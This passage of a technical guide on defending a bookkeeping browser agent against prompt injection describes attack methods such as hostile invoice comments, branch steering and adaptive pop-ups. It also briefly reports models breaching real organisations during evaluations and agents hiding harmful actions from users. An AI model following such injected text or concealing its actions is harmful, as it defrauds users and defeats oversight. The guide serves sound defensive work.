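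Users can also defeat the domain check. According to 1Password's help page, a user who doesn't see the expected login suggested should compare the saved address with the one in the browser and update it if they differ. That is reasonable if a real service has changed its sign-in address, but 1Password also wouldn't suggest the login on a fake site, and a hurried bookkeeper might change the saved address to the fake one. The bookkeeper should update a saved address only after opening the service from a bookmark or confirming the change with the company.

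An outside application may keep its access to an account after the agent signs out. When someone approves this access, the service typically gives the application its own token, which doesn't depend on the browser's cookies. For example, according to OpenAI, Sign in with ChatGPT by itself shares only a name, email address and profile picture, but an application can separately request access to data and actions. Signing out of ChatGPT wouldn't necessarily withdraw that access. A check at the service can reject grants that the task didn't authorise, and the company should also review existing grants regularly.

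### Revocation checklist

Revoking access takes several steps because the browser, the password manager and the two services each keep their own record of it. After each batch, the bookkeeper should do the following:

- Sign out through each site's own menu. Deleting a cookie removes only the browser's copy, and another copy may work until the server ends the session.
- In ChatGPT's cloud browser, clear the data for both sites under Settings > Cloud browser. Future tasks will then need a new sign-in.
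- Close the agent's session so that the password manager discards the logins approved for it.
- Delete any recordings and traffic files that cover a sign-in.

When the company stops using the agent, it should also remove access that would otherwise remain:

- Disable the agent's accounts at both services.
- Disconnect the password manager. For Claude, the setting is under Customize > Connectors in the desktop app.
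- Revoke the token of any service account. Browserbase gives this instruction even for the token in its tutorial.
- Remove connected applications and access tokens at mail.example and books.example.
- Check whether anyone else authorised the same agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps a shared agent's access open while at least one independent authorisation remains, so removing the bookkeeper's alone might not stop it.

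A company with many agents can automate some of this with SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes using SCIM for agents as well as people.

The order matters more if someone may have stolen a credential:

1. Stop the agent and continue from a different computer.
2. Secure the mailbox that receives reset links first, because a thief who can read it could undo every later step. Change its password, end all its sessions, and remove unfamiliar forwarding rules and recovery addresses.
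3. Change the password and end all sessions at books.example. If the harness stored a seed for one-time codes, replace that too.
4. Remove outside applications and access tokens at both services, since some may survive a password change.
5. Read each service's own activity record, and compare suppliers' bank details with an earlier copy. The agent's account of what it did isn't reliable enough for this.
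6. Open both sites in the agent's old browser profile. Each should show a sign-in page. If one still shows the account, its session has survived and the bookkeeper should contact the service.

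## Keeping untrusted page content out of the agent's decisions

Most of the limits described so far let the agent read text from strangers and restrict what it can do afterwards. Another approach is to keep that text away from the model that chooses the actions, so that a fraudster's email can't redirect it. This is difficult because the bookkeeper's agent needs information from the emails.

### Two models and a controller

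In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models. A planning model reads the user's request and chooses the actions, but never reads untrusted text. An isolated model reads the untrusted text, but has no tools, so it can't click, type or send anything. Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them. In an interface agent, the controller would be part of the harness.

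If the bookkeeper's agent had a tool for fetching messages, it would work like this:

1. The planning model requests the newest message. The harness stores the message as a variable called VAR1 and gives the planning model only that name.
2. The planning model requests the invoice total from VAR1, and the harness passes the message to the isolated model.
3. The isolated model returns the total, which the harness stores as VAR2.
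4. The planning model directs the harness to save a draft bill with VAR2 as the amount.

If the message also contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank details, the isolated model may try to follow it but cannot change anything, so the damage is limited to a false total in VAR2. The planning model may read the isolated model's answer directly only if code can check it against a fixed set, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice".

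This design protects the sequence of actions but not the values used in them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers an email and can read private notes. A hostile email leads the isolated model to quote the notes in its reply, and the planning model sends the reply as planned. To prevent this, the harness can tag the notes as private, give the same tag to any answer based on them, and check the tag before sending.

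This kind of tagging is called information-flow control. It usually combines an integrity label, which records whether an untrusted party could have influenced the data, with a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. SOPGuard's labels record only which site the data came from.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the planning model would defeat it. He later said that CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses a flaw in the proposal. CaMeL's planning model writes the whole plan before anything untrusted arrives, and ordinary code then tracks where each value came from.

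### Why screens make the separation hard

A browser returns a message and the controls for handling it on the same page, whereas an email tool returns them separately. The planning model needs to see the page to find the "Save draft" button, or to notice that a banner is covering it or that the session has expired. But if the model sees the whole page, it also reads whatever strangers have written there.

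Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to computer use by having the planning model write a program with a branch for each likely situation before the agent views the screen. While the program runs, an isolated vision model locates buttons and describes the screen. Another isolated query checks the description against a condition in the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and ordinary code follows the matching branch. A hostile page can't add a step because the plan is already complete.

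These plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on a benchmark whose agents use well-defined tools. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently the ones Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation. The isolated version completed 62 of them with five attempts at each, but only 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt. The first-attempt figure is the better guide for the bookkeeper, because extra attempts help only if something can identify the successful one, and a failed attempt on a live accounting service might leave a wrong or duplicate draft. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text by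 which providers charge) as the unprotected agent.

Hostile content can still influence which branch runs, an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, if a plan includes a step that dismisses any cookie notice, an advertisement that looks like one could lead the vision model to return the wrong place to click. The researchers tried comparing the vision model's answers with the page's underlying code and having a second model check them, but they found attacks that got past each check. An allowlist would stop a misdirected click from opening an advertiser's site, but it wouldn't help if the wrong branch stayed within books.example.

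Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, reran this design with newer models. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.3% of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks, compared with 58.3% for an unprotected agent. The exact gap is uncertain because they were comparing the design with one of their own and their setup differed from the original. Still, both papers show that agents complete many fewer tasks when they plan without seeing the screen.

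### Masking part of the page

Untrusted Content Masking (UCM) hides the untrusted parts of a page from the planning model, replacing each with a placeholder such as "user comment" (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, 2026). The menus and buttons remain visible, so the model can choose one action at a time.

When the planning model needs something from a covered region, it asks an isolated model and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a list that the planning model supplies. The harness rejects a sentence because it doesn't fit any of these types. These types work well for invoice amounts and due dates, and the supplier's name could be a choice from the company's existing suppliers. An invoice number that includes letters is harder, so UCM falls back on letting the user approve the exact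 text before the planning model receives it.

On ten purpose-built websites, agents with UCM completed about as many tasks as unprotected agents, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On a copy of GitLab they completed somewhat fewer, because some tasks required text that UCM couldn't return. Allowing user-approved text eliminated the difference.

An answer of the right type can still be false. If the planning model's next step depends on whether an issue is critical, a hostile comment might change the answer from "no" to "yes" and so change what the agent does. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. For cases where an agent has to choose one item from several, they suggest querying the isolated model about each item separately and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering.

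### Labels and rules in SPIDES

SPIDES addresses this weakness by tracking what the planning model has read. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label the elements of their pages. Each element gets two labels:

- **Integrity** is trusted if the operator can vouch for the content, and untrusted otherwise, as for a customer's review.
- **Readers** are the parties that may receive the content. They can be everyone, or the user and any sites the operator names.

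An element without its own labels inherits them from the nearest labelled element that contains it. If there is none, SPIDES treats the element as trusted and public. It treats everything on a site outside the user's list as untrusted and public.

The harness also keeps a label for the context, which is everything the planning model has read. The context starts as trusted and public. If its integrity is *I*<sub>ctx</sub> and its set of readers is *R*<sub>ctx</sub>, the harness hides an element with labels (*I*, *R*) when

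*I*<sub>ctx</sub> = trusted and *I* = untrusted, or *R*<sub>ctx</sub> ⊄ *R*.

It hides anything that would make the context less trustworthy or further restrict who may receive it, and gives the planning model a variable instead.

The agent can send a variable with hidden contents to an isolated model, which stores its answer in another variable, or it can ask the harness to reveal the contents. Revealing untrusted text makes the whole context untrusted. Revealing confidential text limits the context's readers to *R*<sub>ctx</sub> ∩ *R*, the parties allowed to read both the existing context and the revealed text. Nothing reverses these changes, so the context label can only become stricter.

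Before most actions, the harness checks one or both of the following rules.

**Trusted action** holds if neither the context nor the action's input contains untrusted information.

**Permitted flow** holds if the site receiving the data, *o*, is an allowed reader of both the input and the context. Formally, *o* ∈ *R*<sub>arg</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>ctx</sub>, where *R*<sub>arg</sub> is the set of allowed readers of the input and *R*<sub>ctx</sub> is the set for the context.

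| Action | What SPIDES requires |
|---|---|
| Read the page or switch to an open tab | Nothing |
| Fill in a field or select an option without submitting, on any site | Either rule |
| Click, open an address, press a key or submit a form on a trusted site | Trusted action |
| Do the same on any other site | Either rule |
| Run code in the page | SPIDES always blocks it |

If an action fails its test, the harness asks the user.

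Either trusted action or permitted flow is enough for an action that can send data but can't use the user's account to do anything else. If trusted action holds, no stranger influenced the decision, so SPIDES assumes the user wanted the transfer. If permitted flow holds, a stranger may have influenced the decision, but the data is going to a site already entitled to it. A click on a trusted site might pay a bill, which permission to send data there doesn't cover, so SPIDES requires trusted action for that click.

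### One invoice comment and one bank detail

Suppose a supplier's message contains an invoice for 650 and a comment with a request to change the supplier's bank details. The operator of mail.example has labelled message text as untrusted and listed the user and mail.example as its readers.

When the agent opens the message, the harness shows the planning model a variable instead of the text, so the context stays trusted and public. While the comment remains hidden, it can't influence anything the planning model does.

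The planning model now has an isolated model find the total, then reveals the answer. The answer should be 650, but the comment may have caused the isolated model to return something else, including an instruction. The harness can't detect whether this happened, so it marks the context as untrusted and allows only the user and mail.example to read it.

If the planning model then tries to open the supplier's bank details at books.example, the action fails the trusted-action rule and the harness asks the bookkeeper to approve it. But a legitimate click on "Save draft" fails the same rule. Typing the total into the draft also needs approval, unless mail.example has named books.example as a reader. If the agent uses one call each to open a draft, fill it in and save it, a batch of 40 invoices would produce at least 120 approval requests. Starting a new context for each message would avoid prompts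 when the agent opens the next message, but not when it enters the details.

The bank detail is the supplier's account number at books.example. The operator has labelled it trusted, with the user and books.example as its readers. The table shows what happens if the agent tries to email the number through mail.example.

| What the planning model has revealed | Context label | Type the number into a message | Click "Send" |
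|---|---|---|---|
| The account number | Trusted; readable by the user and books.example | Allowed under trusted action | Allowed |
| The invoice comment, with the number still in a variable | Untrusted; readable by the user and mail.example | Ask the user | Ask the user |
| Both | Untrusted; readable by the user only | Ask the user | Ask the user |

In the first row, SPIDES permits the transfer even though mail.example isn't an allowed reader of the number, because nothing untrusted could have caused it. This prevents a stranger from extracting the number, but it doesn't prevent the model from sending it by mistake, so the company should still block sending for this task.

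SPIDES also records readers by site, so permitted flow has the same gap as SOPGuard and can't tell one supplier at mail.example from another.

### Results on MicroNet

To test SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages. It includes a shop, a social network and a search engine, and every element has a correct label. MicroNet has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving information between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are meant to leak private data, and the other half to cause unauthorised actions. The hostile content comes from attackers' own sites, other users' posts and embedded frames.

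The researchers ran each test five times with each of five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They also assumed a very strong attacker. In 50 of the attacks, once the hostile instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's next actions with a fixed sequence that carried out the attack, so the model's own resistance to such instructions couldn't improve the result.

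UCM+ in the table below is the researchers' extension of UCM. Its isolated model can return free text, but the text stays hidden in a variable. Each range runs from the lowest model average to the highest. The results without a defence and the completion rates for SOPGuard and UCM combine figures that the paper reports separately.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
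|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58–91% | None |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58–93% | 0.22 |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 43–68% | None |
| UCM+ | 0% | Fewer than SPIDES with every model | None |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% | 1.84 |

SOPGuard's result on MicroNet is far from the 0.00 it achieved on its own benchmark because MicroNet also includes attacks that SOPGuard doesn't address. In one, a private message directs the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into a public profile on the same social network. SOPGuard detected no transfer between sites, and the address became public in all 25 runs. SPIDES blocked the attack in all 25. Its permitted-flow rule allows the agent to type the address, since the private setting and the public profile belong to the same site, but its trusted-action rule blocks the click on "Save changes".

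In an ordinary task, the agent had to take a product name from one site and look up its price on another. SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES needed no approval in 21. These two cases support the argument that harmful transfers can't be distinguished from useful ones by origin alone.

UCM's overall rate is low, but it is weak against attacks that supply false data the agent needs for a decision, such as which action to take. It blocked all 50 attacks that relied on instructions, while the six that used false data succeeded 43.3% to 63.3% of the time. The attacker's side of these six couldn't be scripted in advance, so the tests used the models' real responses. SPIDES blocked all six, but that result is based on fewer attacks and a weaker attacker than the result for the other 50.

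The 0% for SPIDES also assumes an ideal user. The simulated user approved every request in the ordinary tasks, and in the attacks it refused every request that the attacker had influenced. But in the study by Hossain and colleagues described earlier, human volunteers approved about a quarter of unsafe requests even with the clearest prompt. SPIDES guarantees that certain actions won't happen without approval, but an attack can still succeed if the user carelessly approves it.

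UCM+ blocked every attack without asking anyone, so its result doesn't depend on the user. Because it never reveals hidden values to the planning model, it can't complete some tasks where the next action depends on one. A company whose staff are likely to approve requests without reading them might reasonably prefer UCM+ and do the remaining tasks by hand.

SPIDES needed more approvals than SOPGuard, but SOPGuard let more than half of the attacks through. When Zverev and colleagues added enough approvals to the other defences to match SPIDES's protection, SPIDES generally completed the most tasks with few approvals.

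Hiding text from an agent can even help it complete more tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES completed 67.1% of the tasks, while the unprotected agent completed about 58%. Anthropic's safety filters blocked some of the unprotected agent's responses when it read attachments containing passwords, and SPIDES hid those attachments from the main model.

Zverev and colleagues estimate that each task cost $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence. The estimates don't include discounts for repeated input, so actual prices may differ.

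### Who supplies the labels

SPIDES can protect the bookkeeper's accounts only if someone labels mail.example and books.example correctly. Zverev and colleagues expect site operators to do this, much as operators already supply information for screen readers. The initial work may be modest, since Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to cover the untrusted parts of the three sites they labelled by hand.

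Labelling mistakes are a bigger concern, because SPIDES treats an unlabelled element on a trusted site as trusted and public. If books.example added a comment field without labelling it, the planning model could read strangers' comments there without its context becoming untrusted. Iqbal adds that an operator can't label everything in advance, because third-party scripts add content while the page is running. He cites a test in which one mislabelled element raised the attack success rate against UCM from 0% to 6%.

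Nikolić and colleagues had a language model write the labels. They removed all the page's text and left only its structure, to keep hostile text from influencing the model. Their figures imply that the model missed about 7% of the untrusted groups of elements on Booking.com, roughly 10% on GitLab and none on Reddit.

Seip and colleagues got much worse results when they tested this labelling method on 115 captured web pages. The method left 36.7% or 44.1% of the untrusted free text visible, depending on the model. They counted individual items instead of groups and defined untrusted content more broadly, which probably explains part of the difference. Even with the better results, some hostile text would still reach the planning model.

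#### Prismata

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that needs no help from site operators and tries to limit the damage from labelling mistakes. It uses the tree structure in which a browser stores a page, where a section contains smaller sections, and those contain the buttons and text.

For each button, link or field, a language model decides whether the user's task requires it. The model sees only that element and the sections that contain it, so a hostile comment elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision. A second check starts with the outermost section and works inwards, labelling each section before looking inside it. Everything inside a section marked as customer reviews, for example, counts as user content. Ordinary code then removes content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest of the user content read-only. It also refuses actions on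 controls outside the task.

This method would fail if hostile text appeared in a section that contains a control and nothing had already marked that text as untrusted. Villa and colleagues found 94 such cases among 90,408 pieces of untrusted content from a large sample of websites, or about 0.1%. Language models helped label the sample, so the true rate may be somewhat different.

Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% in tests on copies of popular kinds of website. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. Both rates are low, but even a larger model from the same family scored only 33.6% on this hard benchmark without Prismata.

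All three of the main attacks used pop-ups, which the agent doesn't need to read for the invoice task. It does need to read the invoice, so Prismata would have to leave the message readable, and a hostile comment in it could reach the agent. Prismata should disable the controls for changing bank details or forwarding mail, because the task doesn't need them. But if the comment led the agent to enter a false amount, the agent would be using only permitted controls. Villa and colleagues say Prismata isn't meant to prevent attacks of this kind. The tested version also handles only text, so it doesn't cover hostile images.

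#### Starting with everything hidden

Seip and colleagues reverse the default in their own system, SA-CUA, which covers the whole content area of the screen and uncovers only what its rules identify as trusted. A missing rule may prevent the agent from finishing a task, but it doesn't expose untrusted text. SA-CUA also works in desktop programs because it takes its rules from accessibility information, which both programs and web pages provide.

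On 160 captured screens, SA-CUA left no untrusted free text visible, but it also hid 62% to 77% of the trusted items, depending on the model that wrote the rules. This limited the agents, which completed 30.6% or 38.9% of the ordinary OSWorld tasks, again depending on the model, while unprotected agents completed 58.3%.

SA-CUA can release a hidden value after checking it against a trusted source. For example, code can compare a recipient's address with the user's contact book. The hidden value isn't used to decide what the right answer should be, so text in it can't influence the check. In tests where hostile instructions were presented as a necessary step in the task, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of the tasks with one model, compared with 18.5% for the computer-use version of CaMeL, and no attack succeeded against either. SA-CUA doesn't protect confidentiality, so an agent could still publish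 private information.

Iqbal's system, INTACT, shows the planning model one page element at a time instead of the whole page, and the harness lets the model act only on that element. On 1,091 real pages with added attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got through the planning stage, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planning model. The attacks that got past INTACT's planning stage could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The restriction disrupted 3.7% of the tasks. INTACT doesn't address attacks that span several pages, which matters for a task that moves between mail.example and books.example.

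### Separating reading from acting in the invoice task

The bookkeeper's company could label the pages itself rather than wait for either service to do it. Nikolić and colleagues did this for GitLab by placing a proxy between the browser and the site. The company would then have to check its labels whenever either site changed.

The invoice task is regular enough for a simpler arrangement that uses the two sessions recommended earlier to keep accounting data away from the mail service. In the first session, a script opens each message in the invoice folder, so no model chooses what to click. An isolated model reads the message and returns the four fields. The harness accepts them only if they pass the recommended format checks.

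In the second session, the planning model receives the four fields and enters them at books.example. It never reads the messages, so a supplier's comment can reach it only as a wrong value in one of the fields. The check against purchase orders can catch many false amounts. The invoice number is the least constrained field, so the harness should insert it into the form without showing it to the planning model.

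The script will fail if mail.example changes its layout. It should then stop and notify the bookkeeper instead of handing control to a model that can read the inbox. The company should also check whether suppliers can write anything that appears at books.example, such as a note on a bill or their business name. If they can, the planning model will read strangers' text in the second session too, and the harness will need to cover those parts of the page.

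## Testing the limits and watching them in use

The invoice agent now has two permitted sites, an account that can only save drafts, a short list of fields to copy and a bookkeeper who approves each batch. One wrong setting could disable any of these limits without causing a visible error. The company should test for such mistakes with invented invoices before it gives the agent real ones, and keep testing afterwards because the model, the browser and both websites will change.

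### Setting up the test

The company needs a test mailbox, a dummy business at books.example and a few invented suppliers. Before each run, the tester restores the mailbox and the dummy business to the same starting state, so that changes from one run don't affect the next.

The test machine should have no route to real accounts or to other people's systems. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In a later safety report, it cited incidents in cybersecurity evaluations when it raised its rating of catastrophic risk from very low to low. Before testing, an operator can check the isolation by confirming that a request from the test machine to a harmless outside address fails.

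Testers should score each run by what changed in the accounts. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on nine simulated websites and used ordinary code to run three checks on each site's data. The first checked whether the agent had done the user's task, the second whether the attacker's goal had been achieved and still held at the end, and the third whether harm had occurred during the run but was gone by the end. They also confirmed before each run that the harmful state didn't already exist.

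For the invoice task, the tester would check that each draft has the right four values and that the suppliers' bank details match the original copy. The tester should also read the activity record at books.example, because the agent could change an account number and then change it back. The details would still match at the end, but a payment made in between would have gone to the wrong account.

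The agent's own summary isn't enough to show whether it stayed within its limits, because a successful attack could leave the user with an ordinary-looking answer. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), one judge checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and another checked whether its reply concealed this from the user.

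### Six kinds of run

| Kind of run | Example for the invoice task | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A supplier's message tries to get the agent to change bank details | Whether hostile text can cause harm |
| Harmless text | The same message has a delivery note in place of the hostile text | Whether the agent causes harm without an attacker |
| Authorised action | The bookkeeper asks for a reply to a supplier and approves its exact text | Whether the limits block legitimate work |
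| One detail changed | The bookkeeper names one recipient and the message names another | Whether the limits check that detail |
| Adaptive attack | The tester revises the message after each failure | Whether the defence depends on familiar wording |
| Fooled agent | A script attempts every prohibited action directly | What the limits allow if the model offers no resistance |

**Attack runs** should vary where the hostile text appears. Seip and colleagues divide their tests into three groups. In the first, the hostile text is separate from the item the agent needs. In the second, the agent has to read the text to do its task, and the text presents the harmful action as a necessary earlier step. In the third, the text replaces a value the task requires, such as an amount in the invoice task.

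The style of the text should vary too. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) barred its attack generator from inventing the user's authorisation, impersonating anyone or using known injection patterns, so the messages had to rely on ordinary persuasion. Testing with only blunt commands would give little evidence of how an agent handles messages like these.

**Runs with harmless text** matter because agents also cause harm when nobody attacks them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reconstructed incidents and ran them with five models. With every model, reconstructions without an attacker caused more harm than those with untrusted instructions such as prompt injection. Twelve copied injection attacks on shipped products, and these caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. Developers have had time to defend against well-known attacks, which may explain part of the gap.

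The same researchers looked for causes by editing a session and rerunning the same model at the harmful step. If an edit at least halved the harm, they counted the edited element as a cause. In 94 of the 118 harmful sessions with a known cause, the task had called for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. A bookkeeper who asks an agent to "clear the duplicates" could lose a genuine bill this way. A clearer request or a screen that shows the agent more would help, but an injection filter would not.

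*SEAM* (2026) tests for harm that arises only when an agent combines several individually harmless screens. In the invoice task, one screen might show that the company has already paid an invoice, and another might show a reminder for it under a slightly different number. Tests should therefore run from the inbox to the saved draft, because checking one screen at a time would miss the duplicate.

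Running an agent on authorised tasks shows whether a defence stops attacks by refusing too much. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, tested several guards on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, but the number of ordinary tasks completed fell from 23 to 13 of 32. With a second guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 ordinary tasks. A fixed pattern-matching filter would look best on attack rate alone because it stopped every attack, but in the attacked runs the agent completed only 18 of 64 tasks, compared with 42 without a guard.

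**Runs that differ in one detail** show how precise a limit is. Hossen's two-account test, described earlier, used this method. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) generates attacks that stay close to the user's task and prefers the smallest change that still leaves someone materially worse off, for instance through lost money or disclosed data. It doesn't treat a changed value alone as evidence of harm. If the harness allows drafts within 10% of the purchase order, and the order is for 480, the tester can try drafts for 528 and 529. The harness should save the first and hold the second. The tester can then change the supplier, the invoice number and the due date, one at a time.

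**Adaptive runs** usually find more weaknesses than a fixed set of messages. When Huang and colleagues gave their attacker feedback from earlier runs, its average success rate across eight agents rose from 15.2% to 20.4%. Some of these attacks added text to the user's own instruction, which a stranger emailing the inbox can't do, so the rates don't apply directly to the invoice task.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against a stronger attacker who knew how the defence worked and could revise a pop-up for up to ten rounds. The pop-ups looked like routine website notices, and their buttons led to the attacker's own page or file. Attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and against 11 for agents that also receive a list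 of page elements.

Those defences were detectors, reviewers and added instructions, all probabilistic. The test didn't include a domain allowlist, which would have blocked the attacker's sign-in and permission pages whatever the pop-up looked like.

**Fooled-agent runs** test the limits on the assumption that the model has already failed to resist an attack. Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE this way with scripts. Iqbal instead told a language model to act as a compromised agent that follows injected instructions even when they conflict with the user's task. A script is better for checking a known list of prohibited actions because it attempts every one, but a model may find a route that the tester overlooked.

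### Separating a misled model from actual harm

If a hostile message leads the agent to click "Pay" and the server refuses because the account can only save drafts, the model has failed the test but the account's limits have passed. The company needs both results because they concern different safeguards.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, designed an experiment to measure the two separately. For each request a model makes, let *C* be 1 if the request falls outside the user's task and 0 if it doesn't. Let *E* be 1 if the service carries the request out. Harm, *H*, is then

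*H* = *C* × *E*.

Training the model better can lower *C*. A limit at the service leaves *C* unchanged and lowers *E*.

Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each, a model read hostile text while doing an ordinary task and then generated its next request. The test software saved that request and submitted it unchanged to the service four times, resetting the data before each submission. One submission used a broad credential with no limits on actions. The other three used credentials restricted to the actions and resources that the task needed.

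Sending the same request with each credential makes the comparison fair. If the model had generated a new request each time, it might have produced one to delete a file in the first run and one to read it in the second. The second credential would then have seemed safer even though it had blocked nothing.

Five small open models made 2,054 requests that fell outside the task. The service executed 1,649 of them with the broad credential and none with the restricted ones. The other 405 failed even with the broad credential, so Hagverdiyev doesn't credit the restrictions with stopping them. An operator can make the same correction by running each attack once with the limits off. An attack that still fails provides no evidence that the limits work.

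Hagverdiyev acknowledges that the zero was expected, because the service checked requests against a list the researcher had supplied. The restricted credentials also blocked no permitted requests. But checking requests against such a list can't detect misuse of an allowed action. In an earlier pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice without breaking any rule.

The experiment also included 16 scenarios with harmless text, and a model caused harm in one of these runs. Another harmful request came before the model had read the hostile text. Without controls, a tester would have blamed both on injection.

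After a refusal, each model got one more decision. Between 53.9% and 100% of these decisions were safe, depending on the model and credential, with making no further request counted as safe. No harmful request went through at this stage, but Hagverdiyev didn't check whether the agents finished their tasks. In the invoice test, the tester should check whether the agent goes on to the next invoice after a refusal or abandons the batch.

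A test's result can change considerably depending on what it counts as a successful attack. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents engaged with 52.4% of the pop-ups, but only 17.1% of the pop-up attacks reached the attacker's goal. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) examines a benchmark that counts an attack as successful once the agent calls a harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. Between 5% and 28% of the counted successes included a refusal. Counting these as successes is reasonable if the call itself does the damage, as a payment would.

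In each run of the invoice task, the tester can record whether the agent read the hostile text, whether it proposed an action outside the task, whether the service executed that action, and whether the harm remained at the end. If the agent proposes such actions more often after a model update but the service still executes none, the company is relying more on the draft-only account to block them and should look harder for ways around it.

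### What vendors have measured

Anthropic has published several results for Claude in browsers. They appear to show the success rate of attacks falling from almost a quarter to zero in about a year.

| Anthropic's test | Model | Before new safeguards | With new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot: 123 cases from 29 scenarios | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| 2025 pilot: four attack types specific to browsers | Pilot version | 35.7% | 0% |
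| November 2025: adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Undated help page: known effective techniques combined | Opus 4.8 | Not given | Under 0.08% |
| General release: an evaluation first developed for the pilot | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | Not given |

The models have probably become much harder to redirect, but these rows don't form a single series because both the model and the attacks changed between tests. Anthropic used a set of 123 cases in August 2025, but later let an attacker revise its attempts and counted successes as a share of the attacks each model encountered. Anthropic's help page describes an internal test but doesn't give the number of attempts.

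The starting points also differ. Anthropic's text gives 23.6% as the rate without its safety measures, but the chart beside it shows that figure as the rate for a product with earlier safety measures. In the November results, 8.0% is the rate for the model alone, and the earlier safeguards reduced it only to 7.6%.

Anthropic also points out that the models in its newest comparison reasoned before acting, while those in the November 2025 results didn't use extended thinking. The newest test also ran the models in Cowork, so its result of zero applies to the model and harness together. A company that uses the same model through Browser Use can't assume the same result.

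Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting prompt injection during coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios in the model's system card, the safety report published with its release. But in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks still had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Prompt injection is therefore not solved, and Fortune (2025) reports OpenAI's view that some attacks on AI browsers are likely to persist.

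Agents can be much more vulnerable to attack when they operate a desktop than when they use other tools. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These figures are for an older model than Opus 5, but they show why a company choosing a desktop agent shouldn't rely on coding results.

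TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages succeeded on average 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Attacks written directly to the largest model, Sol, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. The higher rates matter more for the bookkeeper, whose agent reads other people's mail. They cover several kinds of agent, so they aren't specific to browser agents, and TechRepublic notes that they aren't the probability of a breach in a working product.

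The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack rates as high as 92% for models such as GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a Gray Swan test. Those models are now old, and the test didn't measure Chrome's critic or its limits on origins.

The independent tests by Huang and Zhang's groups found much higher rates than Anthropic's latest tests did. They used different agents and defences, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's figures are wrong. Any vendor's figure is most useful for comparing two versions of its own product on the same test. To judge its own deployment, a company needs to test the agent with its own settings and mail.

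### What a small percentage means

Take 0.08% as the chance that one attack succeeds, although Anthropic gives it as an upper limit. If 1,000 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0008)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.55, or 55%.

An attacker who sends an inbox one hostile message a week would take about 19 years to make 1,000 attempts, while one who sends ten a day would take 100 days. Limiting how many messages the agent processes from an unknown sender therefore reduces the risk even if the model stays the same.

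In practice, repeated attack attempts are rarely independent. In Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5, one attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in about 38% of cases after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The Decoder reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. Some set-ups apparently resist repeated attempts while others fail quickly, and a company can't tell from an average which kind it has.

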